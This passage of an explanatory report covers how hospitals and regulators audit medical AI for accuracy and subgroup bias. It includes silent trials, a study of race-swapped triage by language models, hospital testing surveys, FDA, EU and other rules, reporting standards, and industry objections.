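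Saleem and colleagues recommend recalculating performance by group at fixed intervals and making one named person responsible for this. They also suggest tracking how often clinicians override the system for different groups of patients. Liu and colleagues add a "hard stop", a minimum performance level agreed in advance, below which the hospital immediately stops using the system. Agreeing on this level early means staff do not have to argue about withdrawal once they depend on the system.

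A hospital with few readers could have an expert review 20 randomly chosen unflagged patients a week. At the miss rate in the silent trial, this would reveal about ten missed cases among about 1,000 patients a year, which is too slow to detect a sudden failure. The hospital can also monitor the share of patients flagged, which requires no expert labels. If the system normally flags 15% and the figure drops to 8% after a scanner upgrade, the hospital should investigate, although a change in the mix of patients could also cause the drop.

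### Changing one word in a language model's case

Hospitals also increasingly need to audit systems that write text. Generative AI was more widespread than predictive AI in US hospitals by 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. An auditor can test a text-based system by changing a patient's stated race and leaving every other word the same.

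*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five language models on 120 real emergency cases from Boston. For each case, the models had to choose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In each run, five copies of a model answered separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The study tested four arrangements that determined which copies could read one another's answers.

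Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Across all five models, the level changed in 574 of 7,200 comparisons, and the Black version was rated more urgent in 462 of those (80%). Some changes would have occurred even with identical wording, because the models' answers vary from run to run. But random variation would favour each version about equally often, so it can't explain such a one-sided result.

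In their final decisions, the models rated the Black version slightly more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. An average difference of 0.05 would arise if one patient in 20 moved by a full level. The models' typical error, measured against the triage level in the hospital's records, was far larger, at 0.7 to 1.0 levels.

The direction was the same for all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, but they aren't independent confirmations because they all used the same 120 cases. Wang and colleagues also report that every model had at least one arrangement that increased the gap or left it unchanged, but many of these differences are too small to show which arrangement is best.

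Comparing accuracy between groups would not have exposed the problem, because each model's average error on the 60 cases with a recorded triage level was almost the same for the Black and White versions. Reading the explanations would not have exposed it either. In an extra test with two models, the final triage level differed in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

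Telling the final step to be fair, or removing words about race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels. By then, the individual answers already contained the difference. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case at the start eliminated the gap, because the two versions became identical, and accuracy hardly changed. This may work less well with real records, where other details may still reveal a patient's race.

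Wang and colleagues recommend running the whole system once for each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions. This requires no expert labels, so it is especially useful where specialists are scarce. However, it can't show which decision was right, so a system that gave every patient the wrong triage level would still pass if it gave the same wrong level to every version of each patient.

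### How many hospitals test their systems

The most detailed figures come from a US government survey brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. It covers predictive models in electronic health records, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used such models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy with data from their own hospital or health system, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias. Fewer had tested most or all of them:

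| Hospitals that tested most or all models | Accuracy | Bias | Checks after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2023 | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| All, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent hospitals, 2024 | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of multi-hospital systems, 2024 | 76% | 62% | 62% |

These answers probably overstate how much hospitals test locally. One person answered for each hospital, and about half of the hospitals responded. A member of a large health system could count a test that used another member's patients. The survey didn't ask how many patients a test included or who labelled them, so a hospital that checked 20 cases counts the same as one that checked 2,000. A further 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias.

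In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 survey and found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals that buy models are less likely to test them locally, though they may have the most to learn from doing so.

### Audits that small hospitals can afford

Small hospitals can reasonably object that they can't afford all this. The silent trial above required specialists to read images from 500 patients. With three readers and one minute per reading, that takes 25 hours of specialist time, before any discussion of disagreements. The hospital also needs someone to run the software and analyse the results. Saleem and colleagues cite the argument that rural and under-resourced emergency departments lack the money and legal support to introduce AI responsibly. If only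 large hospitals can meet the requirements, patients elsewhere may get either an untested system or none.

Several proposals would share the work of auditing. Nong and colleagues call for technical support, testing tools and training for hospitals that lack them. Saleem and colleagues want developers to disclose performance by subgroup and help hospitals repeat the tests locally. They also recommend sharing data so that researchers can test models on populations unlike those used in training. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) urges hospitals to standardise their measures and documentation, which would make results easier to combine.

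Hospitals can share much of an audit without sharing patients' records. The list of possible failures, the developer's documents and the stress tests are largely the same everywhere. If one hospital finds that a system fails on abnormal bones, the others can check for that failure without repeating the search.

Sharing results between hospitals also helps with small groups. Suppose ten hospitals each have 11 ill patients in a group, and the system finds 90 of the 110. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is 74% to 88%, compared with 52% to 95% for one hospital where it finds 9 of 11. But the combined figure of 82% could hide a hospital where an old scanner lowers the scores and the system finds only 4 of 11, while it finds 86 of 99 elsewhere. Each hospital therefore needs some labelled cases of its own. Even 11 ill patients would expose a failure this large, because the interval for 4 of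 11 ends at 65%, below the combined 82%.

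## What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Medical device laws contain little about labels or subgroup results. Most of the detail is in guidance, which manufacturers don't have to follow, and in reporting standards, which are binding only when a journal or buyer requires them.

### What binds manufacturers in the United States

The FDA regulates most diagnostic software as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through the 510(k) route. This route requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and performance. If nobody tested the older device on patients from a small population group, equivalence gives little assurance that the new device works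 for that group.

Most AI devices belong to class II, the moderate-risk class, and the FDA can set binding conditions, called special controls, for each type of device in it. One of two final orders it published on 30 November 2026 covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that this order's special controls address risks such as false positives and algorithm failure.

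An older regulation, 21 CFR 892.2070, covers software that helps clinicians find abnormalities on medical images. It requires the test set to contain enough cases from important subgroups for the manufacturer to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals. Its examples of subgroups include patients with other diseases and images acquired in different ways, but it doesn't list race, sex or age.

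### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's fullest advice on labels and subgroups is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. That fiscal year ended without a final version. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was now among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, because FDA guidance does not create legal duties.

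The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they established what each patient had (the reference standard), how uncertain that answer is, and what they did with missing or ambiguous results. If the reference standard is clinicians' judgement, the manufacturer should state how many clinicians there were, their qualifications, what information they had, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgements varied. Annotators should work without seeing one another's decisions, and the manufacturer should have a plan for correcting wrong annotations.

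This would expose many of the weaknesses in public datasets, such as labels that software extracted from reports and no expert checked. It is less likely to expose label bias. The draft recommends measuring how much clinicians vary on each task, but not whether they vary more, or miss more disease, in one group of patients than in another. A manufacturer could report good overall agreement even if the labels from one hospital were much worse than the rest.

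Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and developers should not have access to the test data. The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends a mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. Testing at three sites can reveal that a model works in only one place, but three sites can't represent every type of scanner or clinic in the country.

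The FDA advises manufacturers who test on patients abroad to explain how those patients, their diseases and their medical care compare with those in the United States, and says AI devices may need a larger share of American data than other devices do. By the same reasoning, a test at three American hospitals is foreign data for a clinic in Lusaka, even if the FDA has authorised the device.

The draft recommends writing a plan for subgroup results in advance. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and equipment, and, where relevant, the skill of the person using the device. This list is much broader than the demographic groups in most published fairness studies. If demographic records are missing, the manufacturer should explain how it has controlled the risk and why the evaluation is still adequate.

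Under the draft, a subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough, but the draft doesn't define the term. A manufacturer that tested only 20 ill patients in a group could easily miss a serious performance gap.

FDA officials sometimes describe these expectations more strongly than the draft does. The draft recommends that AI algorithms be trained on data reflecting the intended-use population and validated in that population. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, told a conference that all AI algorithms are "required" to be trained on such data, but said only that they "should" be validated in that population.

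After a device goes on sale, the law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. This system depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is less likely in a clinic with no specialist. The draft also recommends monitoring performance. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices in use.

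### Rules for American hospitals

Hospitals also use predictive tools inside electronic health records, such as sepsis alerts, and many of these fall outside FDA review. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each such tool. These include the tool's training data, intended population, validation and performance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, reports that a new federal rule called HTI-5 ends this requirement on 28 December 2026, along with the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Hospitals will then have to obtain the same information through their contracts.

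A second rule applies to hospitals themselves if they receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Hospitals could overlook a chest X-ray model because its only input may be the image, even though the model can infer the patient's age, sex and race from it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model.

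A 2026 rule on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin, may make such bans harder to enforce. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that HHS will no longer treat disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effect regardless of intent, as proof of discrimination under that law. Most performance gaps are disparate impacts, since nobody intends them. Section 1557 is a separate law, and it is unclear how far the change affects hospitals' duties for AI tools.

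### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most specific binding duties on data. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which applies to most diagnostic software. Article 10 then requires the manufacturer to:

- manage how it collects, labels and cleans its data
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors
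- look for biases that could harm health or cause discrimination, and take steps to prevent them
- take account of the geographical and clinical setting where the device is meant to work, to the extent its purpose requires.

The Act also lets manufacturers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The instructions for use must give performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which gives manufacturers considerable discretion.

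As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers should check the text in force before planning around the 2027 date. The EU's existing device regulations already require clinical evidence for a device's stated purpose and target patients, but they have no equivalent of Article 10's detailed duties on training data and bias.

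### The United Kingdom, WHO, India and Brazil

Manufacturers selling in Great Britain must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern diagnostic AI and set no specific rules for subgroup performance. NHS bodies have a separate legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability. This duty gives a hospital a reason to ask for subgroup results, but it doesn't require equal sensitivity across groups. British regulators are still developing their approach to newer systems. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials discussed frameworks for generative AI at a conference in October 2026.

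WHO's guidance can influence countries whose regulators have few staff, although it is not binding on manufacturers. Its *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends testing on independent data that represent the intended population and setting. For tuberculosis software, WHO has also published a method for choosing a local operating threshold, which is useful because the same threshold can give very different results among market visitors in Uganda and clinic patients in Mozambique.

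India regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Rules of 2017. The rules allow the regulator to waive a local clinical investigation for some new devices already approved and sold in countries such as the United States or the United Kingdom. One condition is that nothing suggests the device would behave differently in Indian patients, but a model untested in India will produce no evidence of such a difference. The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethical guidelines recommend clinical and field validation before clinicians use AI on patients, but following them is not a condition of sale.

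A medical software rule that Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, adopted in 2022 (RDC 657) requires manufacturers of AI software to describe the databases they used for training and validation. This helps buyers see where the data came from, but a manufacturer could comply by describing data from another country or from the well-staffed southeast of Brazil.

### Whether any rule requires local evidence

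Some of the binding rules described here require evidence relevant to the intended population, but none requires testing a system on patients from each hospital that will use it. The American regulation on image-analysis software refers to the "intended use population", and Europe's Article 10 refers to the setting where the device is meant to work. Both can be much broader than one hospital. If the stated population is "adults having a chest X-ray", a test at a few large hospitals could nominally cover it while leaving out a rural clinic with an old scanner.

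Requiring a full test at each site would be impractical, because the smallest clinics have the fewest experts to label cases. A more practical rule would require the manufacturer to name the kinds of site, equipment and patients it tested. Hospitals whose setting, equipment or patients differ would then know they need to run their own silent trial.

### The reporting standards

Four international standards aim to make studies and datasets more informative. *STANDING Together* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) has 29 recommendations for people who build or use health datasets. *TRIPOD+AI* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models, including diagnostic ones. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge whether a study of such a model is likely to be biased. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) gives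 30 recommendations for building, testing and using medical AI.

| Standard | Labels and annotators | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Document where the data came from and their known errors and biases | State who is in the data and who is missing; test the model in groups at risk of harm |
| TRIPOD+AI | Describe how assessors established the outcome, and their qualifications if it required judgement | Report performance with confidence intervals for key groups |
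| PROBAST+AI | Judge whether researchers established the outcome in the same way for everyone | Judge whether the participants suit the model's intended population |
| FUTURE-AI | Identify sources of variation in the data, which can include differences between annotators | Record relevant patient attributes, then measure and reduce bias |

*TRIPOD+AI* comes closest to addressing label bias. It asks authors to state whether the outcome was assessed consistently across sociodemographic groups, the comparison missing from the FDA's draft. If the outcome required judgement, it also asks them to describe the assessors' demographic characteristics.

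A complete report can still describe a poor study. Suppose three radiologists labelled the images from a city hospital, and one general clinician labelled those from a rural hospital. A paper that discloses this follows the reporting checklist, but a reviewer using *PROBAST+AI* should mark the study down because any gap in performance between the hospitals could come from the labels. Neither standard sets a minimum level of performance, and a company that never publishes a study does not have to apply either one.

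### What manufacturers disclose

The under-4% figure that Bissoto and colleagues cite appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests for only 3.6% of devices (about 25), their age for about 18%, and any socioeconomic information for fewer than 1%.

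A later review, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), covered 903 devices, 505 of which had a clinical performance study reported in their public documents. Of those 505, 145 (29%) had sex-specific data and 117 (23%) addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. The two reviews counted different things, so their figures can't be compared to tell whether disclosure improved between them.

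*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products authorised for sale in the EU. The median transparency score was 29%, and information about training data was among the main gaps. The sample is small, but it suggests that such gaps aren't limited to American products.

These reviews examined only public documents. Manufacturers may give regulators more than they publish, so a missing subgroup result may still have been calculated. But a hospital choosing between products can't use results it hasn't seen. Walston and colleagues found a similar shortage of subgroup results in published validation studies, so hospitals are unlikely to find many of them in the scientific literature either.

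### Objections from industry

McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two major manufacturers' trade associations consider the FDA's draft at least partly redundant with existing advice. They have a point, because the FDA already has separate guidance on reporting results by age, race, ethnicity and sex, and the draft refers to it repeatedly. But the public summaries suggest that this older guidance has had little effect on what manufacturers disclose. Combining the recommendations and extending them to cover site, equipment and annotators could help, though a binding rule would probably do more.

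The time experts would need is a more serious objection. With 139 ill patients in each of four groups, a prevalence of 10% and nine minutes of expert reading per patient, a test on randomly recruited patients would take about 830 hours. Measuring sensitivity only on patients already known to be ill would reduce this to about 83 hours, although the known cases may be the easier ones. Under the FDA's draft, a manufacturer would need such numbers only for groups it makes a claim about.

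Businesses also warn that strict rules could keep useful tools from patients who lack specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues that a badly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment, and lists better care in underserved communities among the technology's benefits. The Chamber was responding to the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI (2026), not the 2025 draft, but its argument applies to both. Delaying a tool that works in those communities does lead to deaths. But the subgroup and site results are meant to establish whether the tool works there, so the argument supports helping to pay for the tests more than it supports dropping them.

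The dispute over the 31 source attributes was about who reads such information. The federal office behind the HTI-5 rule argued that clinicians rarely opened it during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives estimated savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, which also removes 14 certification criteria, so the attributes account for only part of that sum. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes but did not mention the attributes.

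According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing them, and some pointed out that the intended readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. Low use at the bedside is weak evidence of whether those teams needed the information. A large health system may be able to demand it from a supplier anyway, but small independent hospitals have less bargaining power and were already the least likely to test their models locally.
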